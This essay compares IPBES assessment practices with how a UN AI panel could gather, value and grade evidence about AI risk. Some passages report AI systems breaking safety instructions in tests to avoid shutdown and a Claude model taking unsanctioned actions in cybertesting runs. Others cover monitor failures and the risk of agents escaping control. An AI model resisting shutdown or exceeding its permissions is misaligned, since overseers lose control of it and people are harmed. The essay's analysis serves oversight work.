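The UN AI Panel says that including more languages will require investment, benchmarks and "public data sets". Public data sets are a problem under CARE because any company can train on them, and the community loses its authority to control the data. The Panel may well be right that public data would help most speakers. But a language would appear as "low-resource" in a survey of published papers whether nobody had ever recorded it or its speakers had recorded it and declined to share. A government that didn't know which was true might pay for the wrong thing.

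A panel should therefore ask communities directly, through more than one organisation in each, because some speakers would like the largest AI models to work in their language as soon as possible. The CARE principles concern who may decide about data, and they can't establish whether a company trained on a particular set of recordings. That is a factual question, and usually only the company has the records needed to answer it.

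### Where the comparison with Indigenous knowledge fails

Indigenous knowledge often rests on generations of observation, and the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognises rights over it. What company insiders know about an AI model has neither that long record nor those rights behind it. An engineer may have worked with a model for eight weeks, and the company may replace that model within a year. Trade-secret law does protect companies, but it protects a commercial interest. AI companies also have more power over an assessment than Indigenous communities, which have little say over an IPBES summary. A company can decide whether a panel sees the evidence at all.

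For these reasons an AI panel shouldn't accept a company's own standards of proof, even though the multiple evidence base approach would have it accept a community's standards for that community's knowledge. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, that judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR (2026) considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, its framing and its coarse answer options. Earlier METR research had found that people's answers to such questions are poorly calibrated, meaning that their estimates don't match what happens. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

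METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests and other evidence from after the model's release supported it. The staff were probably right, but their statements alone were not enough to show it.

The rest of the IPBES procedure holds up better:

| Part of the IPBES procedure | Company staff and evaluators | Affected users | Indigenous peoples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record where a claim came from | Yes, with names stored separately | Yes | Yes, naming the community if it agrees |
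| Get consent before using it | From the person who speaks, not from the company | From the user or the family | From the community as well as the speaker |
| Let contributors check the draft | Yes, mainly for details that could identify them | Yes | Yes |
| Accept the holder's own standard of proof | No | For what happened to them, but not for its cause | For their own lands and practices, but not for how a company built its model |

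An AI panel needs to take the most care over whose consent it requires. IPBES asks communities for permission, which protects them as the weaker party. If a panel needed the same permission from an AI company, the company could block bad news about itself, even though it is already the more powerful party. The company should be able to correct errors and ask for specific redactions, but the panel should require consent only from employees who could lose their jobs for sharing evidence.

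### The dismissals at OpenAI

That risk is real. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", which it called a breach of trust. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

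The researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the reason for the dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job. The three wrote in a letter that Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They feared that the way people inside and outside the company had talked about the dismissals would discourage open disagreement about safety.

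An outsider can't tell which account is right, because OpenAI has not said exactly what the researchers shared. A panel would need much the same precautions either way. If OpenAI is right, even experienced staff can misjudge what they may share, so the panel should get the company's rules in writing before it interviews anyone. If the researchers are right, an official channel does not protect the people who use it, so the panel also needs a way to hear from staff without their employer knowing.

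### A near miss, from first contact to print

A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but, as far as anyone knows, did not. Companies sometimes disclose possible examples themselves. Anthropic said in its August report that filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon had not run on its contractors' chats for eleven months. There were 133 million of these chats, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Most news coverage led with the misalignment rating instead.

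Other near misses may never appear in a company's report. Suppose an engineer tells the UN AI Panel that a laboratory's monitoring system failed for nine hours while an AI agent was training with internet access. The team restarted the monitor, nobody noticed any damage, and the company told no one outside.

The engineer's first message should come from a private account and contain no documents. Two people with no ties to AI companies would handle it, so that it doesn't circulate among the Panel's forty members, some of whom work in the industry. They would ask what the engineer saw, what the engineer heard from colleagues, and who else knows. They should also say plainly that the Panel can't stop an employer from firing the engineer, and suggest talking to a lawyer before sending anything more.

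The engineer then consents in stages, first to the two contacts keeping the account, later to them checking it, and finally to the wording. The engineer can withdraw until publication. The contacts store the name separately and remove anything that narrows down the source. For example, if only four people were on duty that Sunday, the day alone could identify the engineer.

Files need protection from outside attackers as well as from employers. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key that gave paid access to public AI models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes they got nothing sensitive. The UN AI Panel would also be an attractive target, so it would be safest not to keep documents it doesn't need.

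The next step is to check the story without exposing the engineer. If the contacts asked the company about a nine-hour failure on a Sunday, managers would know that someone had talked. They could instead ask every leading developer to list all monitoring failures of more than an hour in the past year. The answers would also show whether this laboratory is unusual. An evaluator with inside access could compare the company's list with its records, if the evaluator's agreement with the company allows this. The engineer might have a grudge or own shares in a competitor, which is a reason to check the account more carefully but not to discard it.

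Once the Panel has drafted a passage, the company gets two weeks to correct it and to request redactions, with a reason for each. The Panel decides, and tells readers if it has removed something important. The company can also publish its own version, so that readers can at least see where the two accounts differ. For example, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out alongside an independent report on the same tests, in which a Claude model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

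The engineer reads the passage last, because the company's corrections may have added a detail that points to the source. What the Panel can print depends on how far the checking got:

| What the Panel has | What it prints |
|---|---|
| The engineer's account only | Nothing about this incident, but the developers' answers about monitoring failures in general |
| A second witness who was also there, but no records | That two people described such a failure and that the Panel could not examine the records |
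| Records that an independent evaluator has examined | The failure as a finding, with its basis |

The first row will keep some true stories out of the report. That is a real loss, but if a panel printed an anonymous claim and had to retract it, companies and governments would be much quicker to dismiss the next one.

If the evaluator confirms the failure, the passage might read:

*In 2026 one developer's system for monitoring an AI agent failed for several hours during training, while the agent had internet access. A person with first-hand knowledge described the failure to the Panel, and an independent evaluator confirmed it from the company's records. The company says that the agent did no harm. The evaluator could not verify this, because the monitor recorded nothing while it was down.*

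The passage leaves out the day, the engineer's job and the company's name. No government can question an unnamed developer, so the Panel should include the name if the engineer agrees that doing so is safe. Even without the name, a minister can act on the last sentence by asking every developer whether it keeps a second record for when the monitor fails.

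## Reporting values that have no common unit

Suppose a proposed dam would supply a city with electricity but flood a sacred site. A minister who has all the facts still has to decide how much each of them matters, because surveying the electricity supply or the site won't give the two a common unit. IPBES addressed this problem in its values assessment. The *Summary for policymakers of the methodological assessment* (Pascual, Balvanera and colleagues, 2022) sets out the main findings.

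### Four layers of value

"Value" can mean a principle such as justice to one person, the worth of this year's catch to another, and a number in a spreadsheet to an official. The IPBES typology classifies these meanings in separate layers.

The deepest layer is *worldviews*, the ways people understand the world, and their associated knowledge systems. Some worldviews put people first, some emphasise the worth of nature itself, and some have no single centre and focus on relationships between people and other beings. *Broad values* are principles and life goals, such as prosperity or stewardship. *Specific values* are judgements about why nature matters in a particular situation. *Value indicators* are the biophysical, monetary or sociocultural measures and descriptions that appear in reports.

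A disagreement about values can look like a disagreement about measurement. Two people who argue over whether to count fish in tonnes or in species may disagree about why fish matter. Better counting won't help them much. A report probably won't change their minds, because broad values mostly form early in life and change slowly, though specific values shift more easily with circumstances.

The specific values come in three types:

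- *Instrumental* value is worth as a means to an end, as when a lake supplies fish to eat.
- *Intrinsic* value is the worth of a species or habitat as an end in itself, whatever people get from it.
- *Relational* value is the worth of a relationship with nature, or between people through nature, such as care, belonging or a family's identity as fishers.

One way to tell instrumental value from relational value is to ask what a replacement would preserve. If a family lost its lake and another lake supplied just as many fish, the second lake would replace the instrumental value but not the family's tie to the first.

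*Why nature matters*, a literature review for the assessment, acknowledges that the boundaries are still fuzzy. *Diverse values of nature for sustainability* (2023), an article in *Nature* by the assessment's authors, gives the example of "intrinsic value". Many philosophers use the term for worth that is unrelated to the well-being of the person judging it. Economists tend to think that intrinsic value is related to that person's well-being, though not to their own use of nature, which lets economists look for a price.

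Cutting across the layers are four "life frames", or ways in which people relate to nature. The article illustrates them with a wetland:

| Life frame | Broad values | A specific value | A possible indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living *from* nature | Prosperity, livelihood | Fish to sell at market | Tonnes of fish |
| Living *in* nature | Belonging, health | A fishing community's sense of place | Ratings of special places |
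| Living *with* nature | Stewardship, responsibility | The right of fish to exist | Number of fish species |
| Living *as* nature | Oneness, harmony with nature | Fish as members of one's kin or clan | Stories of sacred places |

IPBES doesn't rank the frames, and one person can hold several. IPBES also sorts what people gain or suffer from nature into categories called "nature's contributions to people". The frames add to these categories by showing why the same contribution matters differently to different people.

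### Four families of valuation methods

Researchers have more than 50 methods for finding out what people value. Pascual and colleagues group them by where the information comes from. The percentages are shares of the studies that the assessment reviewed in depth:

- *Nature-based* methods (68%) measure nature itself, for example by mapping which forests protect a town from floods.
- *Statement-based* methods (12%) ask people, through surveys about what they would pay or through group discussion.
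- *Behaviour-based* methods (11%) observe what people do, for example by comparing the prices of similar houses near a park and far from one.
- *Integrated* methods (9%) combine several sources, as when a group scores each option against a list of criteria.

The choice of method partly determines the answer. House prices are fairly reliable evidence, but only about people who buy houses. Surveys reach more kinds of people and values but are generally less reliable. *Balancing landscape values and tourism choices*, which applied the typology in a protected area, found that answers varied with the method even within one survey. Some local people gave little priority to attachment to place when they marked values on a map, but then stressed it when they described the landscape in their own words.

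Indigenous and local communities also have their own procedures. They may patrol a shared territory to check its soil, pasture and wildlife before setting hunting quotas, and some consult ancestors or spiritual beings. Pascual and colleagues warn that forcing these practices into the four families can misrepresent them.

### Who took part in the studies, and who used them

The assessment found about 79,000 valuation studies and reviewed 1,163 in depth from a 2010 to 2020 sample. Of the values measured, 74% were instrumental and the rest were intrinsic or relational. Living from nature was the most common frame, at 41%, while living as nature made up 5%. Fewer than one study in ten covered more than one frame.

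Affected people had little part in most of this work. Some stakeholders took part in 44% of the studies, according to Pascual and colleagues, although the later *Nature* article implies 38%. Usually they only supplied data. Researchers consulted them on the findings in 2% of studies and involved them at every step in 1%. Some researchers may have consulted people without mentioning it, but few are likely to have done so throughout a project without reporting it.

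The summary's best-known figure is that less than 5% of published valuation studies report being used in a decision. It comes from a different sample, which Barton, Chaplin-Kramer and colleagues (2022) describe in *Value expression in decision-making*, a chapter of the full assessment. Twenty-six reviewers classified 1,900 studies published over three decades. By their raw count, 15.7% documented some use. A check then showed that they had often misclassified studies and that the true share could be as low as 3.6%.

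Barton and colleagues also separated studies that stakeholders had started, which they counted as actual use, from studies in which researchers were testing a method. Actual use was between 1% and 4.3%. So "less than 5%" is right for actual use, but it is right only near the bottom of the range for documented use of any kind.

Even the careful version measures only what papers report, so it can miss a study that a ministry uses years after publication. It can also overstate use, because studies that authorities reject are less likely to appear in print, as the chapter's authors told a reviewer in the review comments that IPBES published.

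Studies that put a price on nature were slightly more likely than others to document use when researchers had initiated the study, and no more likely when stakeholders had. This weakens one common argument for prices, that they are what governments listen to.

### Should everything have a price?

*Toward a relational biodiversity economics* (Kenter, Carmenta and colleagues, 2025) argues for a different kind of economics, but it also describes the conventional way of pricing nature. Economists add up what a forest is worth as timber, as flood protection, and as an option for future use. They include "nonuse" value, such as what people would pay to keep alive a species they will never see. They then sum these amounts over everyone affected and compare the total with the cost of protecting the forest.

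Expressing values in money lets an official compare a forest with a road. An economist can also argue that governments make such trade-offs whether or not anyone calculates a price. A cabinet that approves a dam despite the loss of a sacred site has decided that the electricity matters more, and without a figure for the site, its loss may count as zero.

Bob Watson, a former chair of IPBES, reviewed a draft that implied a decision was flawed unless the process was deliberative, included everyone and covered the full range of values. He replied that partial studies were "certainly better than none" and that he could not think of one case in Britain or the United States that had met those conditions.

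Opponents of a single scale argue that some losses have no substitute. In Kenter and colleagues' example, another woodland cannot replace people's ties to this one or the inherent worth of what lives in it. A payment may compensate someone for lost timber, but not for the loss of a grave or a shrine.

A more technical objection to measuring values in money is that what people are willing to pay depends on what they can afford, so a rich visitor's wishes can outweigh a poor fisher's livelihood. An analyst can correct for this by giving more weight to people on low incomes, and can give future generations more weight by discounting later effects less steeply. Only 5% of the reviewed studies used the available guidance on fairness when they added values up. The choice of weights is a value judgement that can change the result, but a reader can't see it in the final figure.

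Some economists accept part of this and suggest setting legal limits for what cannot be replaced and prices for the rest. A government could rule out flooding the sacred site and then compare the costs of the remaining places for a dam. Kenter and colleagues cite research suggesting that the line between replaceable and irreplaceable is not fixed, because people's willingness to accept substitutes varies with their income and their attachment to a place.

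IPBES calls values *comparable* when they have the same measure, such as hectares of habitat lost and restored. It calls them *compatible* when they have different measures but an analyst can still show them together, for example on one map. Otherwise they are *incommensurable*, and decision-makers should consider them in parallel, through discussion with the people affected. Fewer than 1% of the reviewed studies used this approach. Another 56% did not try to bring values together, and usually listed figures in separate columns with no process for weighing them.

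A single price seems most useful when the losses are replaceable and fall on the same people who gain. A dam that floods one community's shrine to supply another community with electricity meets neither condition.

### Does the typology help anyone choose?

The minister can use the typology to say that the electricity has instrumental value and the shrine has relational value, but this does not make the decision easier. *Value pluralism supports portfolio approaches in conservation* defends the idea that several values can be correct even when they conflict, though it concedes that a single fundamental value provides decisiveness and clarity.

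Reviewers of the draft also wanted more help. Watson asked for a critical assessment of each technique's strengths and weaknesses, and the final summary compares methods by relevance, reliability and cost. Rocio Moreno-Sánchez, who works at a conservation organisation, asked which methods suit which groups of people. In the comments IPBES released on the methods chapter, the authors replied that this was "not so easy to answer".

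Defenders of the typology reply that it was never meant to rank values. *Diverse values of nature for sustainability* argues that when values are incommensurable, none has priority by definition, but decision-makers must include values they would otherwise miss and give reasons for their priorities. Societies already have principles for hard cases, such as precaution when the consequences of a decision are largely unknown. Another reply is that a government need not always choose one value over the others. It can use a mix of policies, such as strict protection in one forest and managed logging in another.

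One case offered alongside the typology is Chilika Lagoon in India, which went onto an international list of degraded wetlands in 1993 and came off it in 2001. Before the restoration, decisions had focused on extractive uses, including fish farming, or on strict conservation. A new authority also took account of traditional fishers, and monitoring covered water flow, incomes and the fishers' relationship with the lagoon's dolphins. The case shows that attention to several kinds of value can accompany a good result, but it doesn't show that officials need the typology to get one, because the restoration came two decades earlier.

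The assessment gives a more useful answer in its description of four paths to sustainability, which emphasise economic reform, lower consumption, local stewardship and protected areas respectively. Their supporters disagree about whether nature matters mainly as an asset, as a relationship or for its own sake. But all four paths are based on justice towards future generations and respect for nature's physical limits. A policy that depends only on those shared values can go ahead even if the other disagreements remain.

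In *The pitfalls of plural valuation*, Jacobs, Kelemen and colleagues (2023), several of whom worked on the assessment, raise the more serious worry that recognising more values can be counterproductive if the same people keep the power to decide. In North America, organisers of buffalo restoration projects asked Indigenous people about their kinship with the animals. The answers strengthened the ecologists' case for reintroducing buffalo, but the projects had no plan to give the communities back control of their territory. Jacobs and colleagues say the summary underplays such problems because 139 governments had to negotiate its text.

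### What people weigh differently about AI

Disputes about AI involve at least four considerations that people weigh differently: harm that is already happening, the chance of a future catastrophe, whether a loss can be undone, and whether the people exposed to a risk agreed to it.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) makes an unusually explicit argument about some of these values. He compares developing AI that far exceeds human abilities to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, because people now alive will die anyway and such an AI might let them live longer and better. In his models, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

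The paper states the value behind this result, a "person-affecting" stance that here considers only what is good or bad for people who already exist. In the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explains that he left out, for length, an analysis from an impersonal perspective, which would aim to minimise the risk of existential catastrophe. Someone who also counts people who might live in future centuries would give extinction far more weight and could use similar models to argue for a long delay.

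The mathematician Olle Häggström responds in *full speed ahead* that pushing for speed is "abhorrent" given the present circumstances. His reference to circumstances suggests that the two may also disagree about facts, perhaps about how safe the technology is now.

The surgery comparison also leaves out consent. A patient can refuse an operation, but most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill have no say in whether a company takes the risk. This doesn't automatically favour delay, because patients who would die waiting for a new treatment have not agreed to wait either.

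An AI panel could sort these considerations the way IPBES does. Deaths caused and deaths avoided are comparable. Reports of medical mistranslation and data on who speaks which language are compatible, since one map can show both. Consent has no unit, so the panel should describe, alongside the numbers, who had a say and who did not.

### An invented example: delaying AI for a year

All the figures in this example are invented. A government is considering a one-year delay to the most capable AI systems. The delay would hold up medical uses that, on the evidence of completed trials, would save 60,000 lives. A catastrophe would kill 10 million people, and the delay would make one less likely. (Where a panel would get such a probability is a separate problem.)

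If the delay cuts the probability of catastrophe by 1 percentage point, it saves 100,000 lives in expectation (1% of 10 million), which is 40,000 more than the 60,000 lost because of the delay. If it cuts the probability by only 0.1 points, it saves 10,000 lives in expectation, which is 50,000 fewer than are lost. The break-even point is 0.6 points.

Some people would give extra weight to a catastrophe because survivors might never rebuild what it destroyed. If irreversible loss counts tenfold, the smaller cut is worth as much as 100,000 lives, and delay is again the better choice. Other people would count only documented harm. No such catastrophe has happened, so by their count the delay loses 60,000 lives and saves none.

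| Value position | Delay cuts the probability by 1 point | Delay cuts it by 0.1 points |
|---|---|---|
| Every expected death counts equally | Delay wins: 100,000 against 60,000 | Delay loses: 10,000 against 60,000 |
| Irreversible loss counts tenfold | Delay wins: 1,000,000 against 60,000 | Delay wins: 100,000 against 60,000 |
| Only documented harm counts | Delay loses: 0 against 60,000 | Delay loses: 0 against 60,000 |

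A better estimate of the probability would settle the verdict only for people in the first row. People in the other two rows reach the same verdict in both columns, so a government that responded to them by commissioning more research on the probability would waste its money.

The positions also need exact wording. The deaths of 60,000 patients are irreversible too, so applying the tenfold weight to them as well would give the same comparison as the first row. The extra weight has to apply only to losses from which a whole society cannot recover. The third row depends on the completed trials. If the 60,000 were only a forecast, someone who counts only documented harm would have to ignore it, leaving nothing to count on either side.

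No verdict on this delay holds in all three rows. But suppose the medical uses run on older systems, so the government can exempt them. If the delay has no other drawbacks, it is then the better choice in the first two rows and does no harm in the third, whichever probability is right.

This suggests a rule for an AI panel: report which conclusions hold under every value position, and name the value on which each of the others turns. For the example, the panel could write:

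*A delay that exempts medical uses is at least as good as no delay under all three positions. If the delay holds up medical uses, the answer depends on values. For people who count every expected death equally, it is worthwhile only if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.6 percentage points. People who give irreversible loss ten times the weight should favour it even at 0.1 points. People who count only documented harm should oppose it in either case.*

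The panel would print its account of consent alongside its other findings, because some people think nobody may impose a risk of mass death on others without their agreement, even if the expected benefits outweigh the expected harms.

The panel should take "every value position" to mean every position that people actually hold, because somebody could always invent one that defeats a given conclusion. It should fix the list of positions before it sees the results. It shouldn't draw up the list alone, because its members may not think of what matters to a patient waiting for treatment or to a community that never wanted the technology. The panel could ask such people for their positions at the start and show them the draft findings later, a step that only 2% of the valuation studies took.

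If two members differ over whether the delay cuts the probability by 1 point or by 0.1, they disagree about a fact, and the panel should examine their evidence. It is tempting to call any awkward disagreement a matter of values, because then nobody has to decide who is right.

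## Grading thin evidence

When panel members disagree about a fact, a minister needs to know how good the evidence is. IPBES authors use confidence terms, which are fixed phrases for how much evidence supports a finding and how far experts agree on it. They must attach one to every key finding in a chapter's executive summary and in the summary for policymakers.

### The four boxes

In its guide for authors, IPBES arranges the four main terms on two axes, one for the quantity and quality of the evidence and one for agreement:

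| | Limited evidence | Robust evidence |
|---|---|---|
| High agreement | *Established but incomplete*: experts generally agree, but there are few studies, or the studies address the question imprecisely | *Well established*: a comprehensive synthesis, or several independent studies that agree |
| Low agreement | *Inconclusive*: a suggestion or speculation, with little or no evidence | *Unresolved*: several independent studies that reach different conclusions |

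Agreement means that the data, the literature and the wider field agree. A chapter team can't call a finding well established just because its own members agree on it.

The pollination assessment has examples of three of the terms. According to the assessment, it is well established that wild bees on farmland become much scarcer a few hundred metres from field margins and patches of natural habitat. It grades the decline of many wild bees and butterflies in north-west Europe and North America as established but incomplete. It grades as unresolved the claim that honey bees introduced to new regions have changed how pollinators visit native plants. IPBES expects authors to use "inconclusive" rarely, for matters that science has not established but policymakers care about.

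Authors choose a grade by judgement, after assessing the type, quantity, quality and consistency of the evidence, and then the level of agreement. IPBES suggests that each author write down a grade before the team discusses it, because groups tend to converge on a view that someone has voiced and become overconfident in it. The chapter must include a "traceable account" of how the team reached its grade. The summary gives the chapter section in curly brackets, so readers can trace a headline back to the studies.

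If observations or models yield a probability, authors can add a term from a separate likelihood scale. "Likely" means more than 66% and "very likely" more than 90%. Authors who don't mean those numbers have to use another word, such as "probably". "About as likely as not" covers 33 to 66%, and IPBES forbids authors to use it when they don't know. At least one term is ambiguous, since "virtually certain" is both a subdivision of "well established" and the likelihood term for more than 99%.

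In its guide, IPBES gives authors two pieces of advice that can conflict. It asks them to word findings in terms of what they know, and to avoid "unresolved" and "established but incomplete" where they can. It also asks them not to leave out improbable events with severe consequences just to reach consensus. An author who followed the wording advice literally would have little to write about a severe event that nobody understands well.

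IPBES took its likelihood scale from the IPCC but uses different confidence terms. Under guidance from 2010, IPCC authors rate evidence as limited, medium or robust and agreement as low, medium or high, giving nine combinations. They can then convert the result into one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high. This scale is finer than the IPBES one, and officials can understand it without having the terms explained. But "low confidence" could mean that hardly anyone has studied a question, or that many have studied it and disagree. The IPBES terms distinguish between these situations. This is useful for AI because more studies are the obvious remedy when there are few, but may not help much when experts disagree about what the existing ones mean.

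### The million threatened species

In May 2019 IPBES reported that about one million animal and plant species were threatened with extinction. The figure became the best-known finding of its Global Assessment. Purvis, in *A million threatened species?*, explained how the authors had reached it, having worked on the estimate as one of them. The sum is short:

| | Species | Share threatened | Threatened species |
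|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 5.5 million | 10% | 550,000 |
| Other animals and plants | 2.6 million | 25% | 650,000 |
| Total | 8.1 million | | 1,200,000 |

Purvis gives 625,000 for the second row, which looks like a slip, because a quarter of 2.6 million is 650,000. Purvis also describes the 5.5 million insects as 75% of all species, when they are 68%. If insects made up 75%, the total would be about 1.1 million. Neither discrepancy changes the headline figure, and Purvis says there was no point in being more precise than one million.

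The total of 8.1 million species comes from a 2011 paper by Mora and colleagues. Biologists have named only about 1.7 million animals and plants, but they know the larger groupings, such as orders and families, much more completely. In well-studied groups, the ratios between one level of classification and the next are fairly regular. Mora and colleagues used those ratios to estimate the total number of species, including those not yet described (Purvis, *How did IPBES Estimate '1 Million Species At Risk of Extinction'*).

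The 25% is an average across the groups that the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN) has assessed for its Red List of threatened species. It is based on nearly 100,000 species. The evidence for the insect rate was much weaker. The best of it covered dragonflies worldwide, but bees, butterflies and some beetles only in Europe. Estimates ranged from 10 to 15%, and the total is based on 10%. Each percentage point on the insect rate changes the total by 55,000 species, so a rate of 15% would have raised it to nearly 1.5 million.

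The number of species matters even more. Purvis puts most careful recent estimates between 5 and 20 million. With the same proportions, 5 million species would include about 740,000 threatened ones, and 20 million almost 3 million.

The summary for policymakers grades the estimate "established but incomplete". That grade suits the 25% figure, since many assessments support it and the gaps are clear. The grade is generous for the insect rate, which the authors called "tentative". The guide recommends separate grades when one finding depends on another, and the total here depends on at least three estimates of different quality.

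Some critics thought the total was too high, and others thought it was too low. Reason's *U.N. Says 1 Million Species Will Go Extinct* added up the threatened amphibians, sharks, corals and marine mammals, got about 3,680 species, and argued that insects were where the numbers "really get boosted". Scientific American's *What Losing One Million Species Means for the Planet—and Humanity* argued that there are probably far more than 8 million species, so more must be at risk.

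The criticism in Reason is partly right, because insects supply almost half the total and the evidence for them is the thinnest. But the four groups were only examples, and IUCN had already documented more than 27,000 threatened species. Even if no insect were threatened, the total would still be about 650,000 animal and plant species. The headline also changed "threatened" to "will go extinct". A species in the mildest threatened category has at least a 10% chance of dying out within 100 years, which is alarming but does not mean that it will die out.

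Another critic, Patrick Moore, argued that an estimate could not be scientific if it included species nobody had described. Purvis replied that the estimate used the same threat rate for undescribed species as for known ones, and that the real rate was probably higher. Undescribed species tend to have smaller ranges, and many live where people have already destroyed much of the habitat. Purvis could answer the charge that IUCN had warned against using its data this way by quoting IUCN, which called the assessment a good example of how to use the data.

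Purvis also wrote at length about critics' motives and competence. This was a mistake, because the arithmetic was a better defence and some readers had fair reason to be suspicious. IPBES had released only the summary, so outside readers couldn't follow the references in curly brackets back to the chapter and find the calculation. An AI panel that publishes a striking number should print the calculation beside it on the same day.

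### How the AI reports mark uncertainty

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI used no graded confidence terms in its preliminary report. It hedged with ordinary phrases such as "may lead to" and "evidence is accumulating", which leaves readers to guess how confident the panel is in each claim. The executive summary has no reference numbers or pointers to the chapters, so readers can't trace its statements to the evidence.

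Without fixed terms, the wording drifts. In the executive summary, reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are "lacking". In the governance chapter, they "remain underdeveloped", which implies that they exist in some form. The central warning on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's web page is that safeguards "cannot keep pace" with AI's capabilities, although the report mostly finds that they are *not* keeping pace. If the members had needed to agree on a grade for each statement, they would probably have noticed that the versions differed in meaning.

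The Panel lists seven areas in which it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including productivity, jobs, biological misuse and whether governance instruments work. Loss of control is not on the list, though the Panel treats it elsewhere as a possible route to catastrophe. The list gives only examples, so the omission may mean nothing. But a reader could reasonably infer that the evidence is firmer on loss of control than on jobs, which is hard to believe.

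*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also marks uncertainty in words. It calls the evidence "uneven", says which risks now have robust empirical support, such as harms from AI-generated media, and identifies evidence gaps where uncertainty is high. Computer Weekly reports that it describes a disagreement about jobs between people who expect new work to offset the losses and others who expect large falls in employment and wages. It also sets out several paths for AI up to 2030, including one in which progress slows or plateaus, according to Australia's Department of Industry's *International AI safety report 2026*. A reader learns more from this than from a general warning about uncertainty, but still can't quickly compare how well different findings are supported.

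Both groups write about the "evidence dilemma", in which governments either act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities because scientific understanding is thinnest there, which makes the dilemma most acute. A report whose topics are chosen this way will have few well-established findings about the future, however good its authors are.

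A confidence term describes only the evidence available now. A minister deciding whether to act or wait also needs to know whether waiting would improve that evidence. A list in the IPBES guide can help, though it was designed for another purpose. It gives four sources of low confidence: vague words, inherently unpredictable systems, limits of methods and data, and differences in how people understand the world. Authors are supposed to name the source in their traceable account. Clearer definitions can fix vague words, and research can reduce the limits of methods and data, but it can't make a chaotic system predictable.

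An AI panel could list the source next to each grade and state what evidence would change the grade. The UN AI Panel already describes some evidence that might, such as reports of incidents after a model's release and findings from independent evaluators with deeper access. Within a year or two, this evidence could show how often deployed agents ignore instructions. It can't show how often AI catastrophes would occur, because measuring that would require catastrophes to happen.

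### Three statements from the UN AI Panel

Applying the four terms to the Panel's own statements is harder than it looks, because each statement contains more than one claim. The grades below are one reasonable reading:

| Subject | Claim | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking safety instructions | AI systems have done this in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down | Well established |
| | They would do it in ordinary use | Inconclusive |
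| Biological misuse | AI lowers the expertise needed to make a dangerous agent | Established but incomplete, or unresolved if sound studies conflict |
| | AI makes a deliberate pandemic much more likely | Inconclusive |
| Methods of control | Nobody has published a method that reliably keeps control of highly autonomous systems | Established but incomplete |
| | No such method is possible | Inconclusive |

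A few sound experiments by independent groups are enough to support the laboratory claim, because it is only about whether the behaviour has occurred. Researchers disagree about what the behaviour means, and more tests of the same kind may not settle that question, so "unresolved" would be the right term for it. The same experiments can therefore justify three different grades, depending on whether the claim is about the test, its interpretation or the world outside the laboratory.

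On biological misuse, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes that studies show AI "progressively lowering the expertise threshold" for developing and deploying bioengineered agents, but that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood. It names no studies at that point, so readers can't check whether the studies agree, and the choice between the two terms in the table depends on that agreement. Experts could also agree, on excellent grounds, that they understand the risk poorly, and an author might then print "well established" after that statement. The grade should therefore apply to a claim about the risk itself.

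The statement about control is a negative, so it is hard to prove. Purvis describes the same problem with extinction. Surveyors have to search a species' whole range and fail to find it before anyone can record it as extinct. An AI panel can't search everywhere it would need to, because some of the evidence would be inside companies. Adding "published" to the claim lets the panel check it, and still leaves room for a company to come forward with a method that works.

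### Where the scheme fails for catastrophic risk

Four of the claims in the table are easy enough for a minister to use. A claim such as "AI agents could escape human control and cause mass deaths" is harder to use. Experiments and incidents can show parts of the mechanism. Agents sometimes break rules, models sometimes recognise tests, and oversight has gaps. But there are no past catastrophes to count, so we can't estimate a frequency from this evidence.

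Despite its faults, the million-species estimate had two kinds of support, and an AI panel has nothing similar for mass deaths. Biologists could check their ideas about extinction risk against birds and mammals, about 1.5% of which have died out since 1500. A separate analysis found that about half a million land species no longer had enough habitat to survive in the long run. That figure measures something different from the number of threatened species, but it made the rough size of the estimate more believable.

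Because the evidence is so thin, an author using the IPBES scheme would have to grade the sentence about mass deaths "inconclusive". Many readers will take this to mean "probably nothing". The guide's definition encourages that reading by using the phrase "suggestion or speculation". IPBES's glossary defines the term better, as limited evidence "recognising major knowledge gaps".

IPBES warns authors that its confidence terms are not probabilities, but the warning is in a guide that ministers don't read. A panel could make this clearer by also grading the opposite claim. "AI agents will not escape human control and cause mass deaths" is also inconclusive, for the same reasons. Printing the two claims together makes it much harder to mistake a lack of evidence for reassurance. Similarly, the guide recommends that an author who reports a 10% chance of dying also report the 90% chance of surviving.

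Readers can similarly mistake low agreement for low risk. Suppose half the experts put the chance of a disaster at 10% and the other half at zero. A panel would have to record low agreement, but the average estimate is still 5%, and no regulator would accept a 5% chance that a bridge will collapse.

Authors may also understate a risk even when no rule requires it. Keynyn Brysse and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama", because professional norms such as restraint and scepticism make an alarming mistake more embarrassing than a reassuring one. One of their examples is sea level. The IPCC's 2007 report projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range excluded any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow, because scientists did not understand it well enough.

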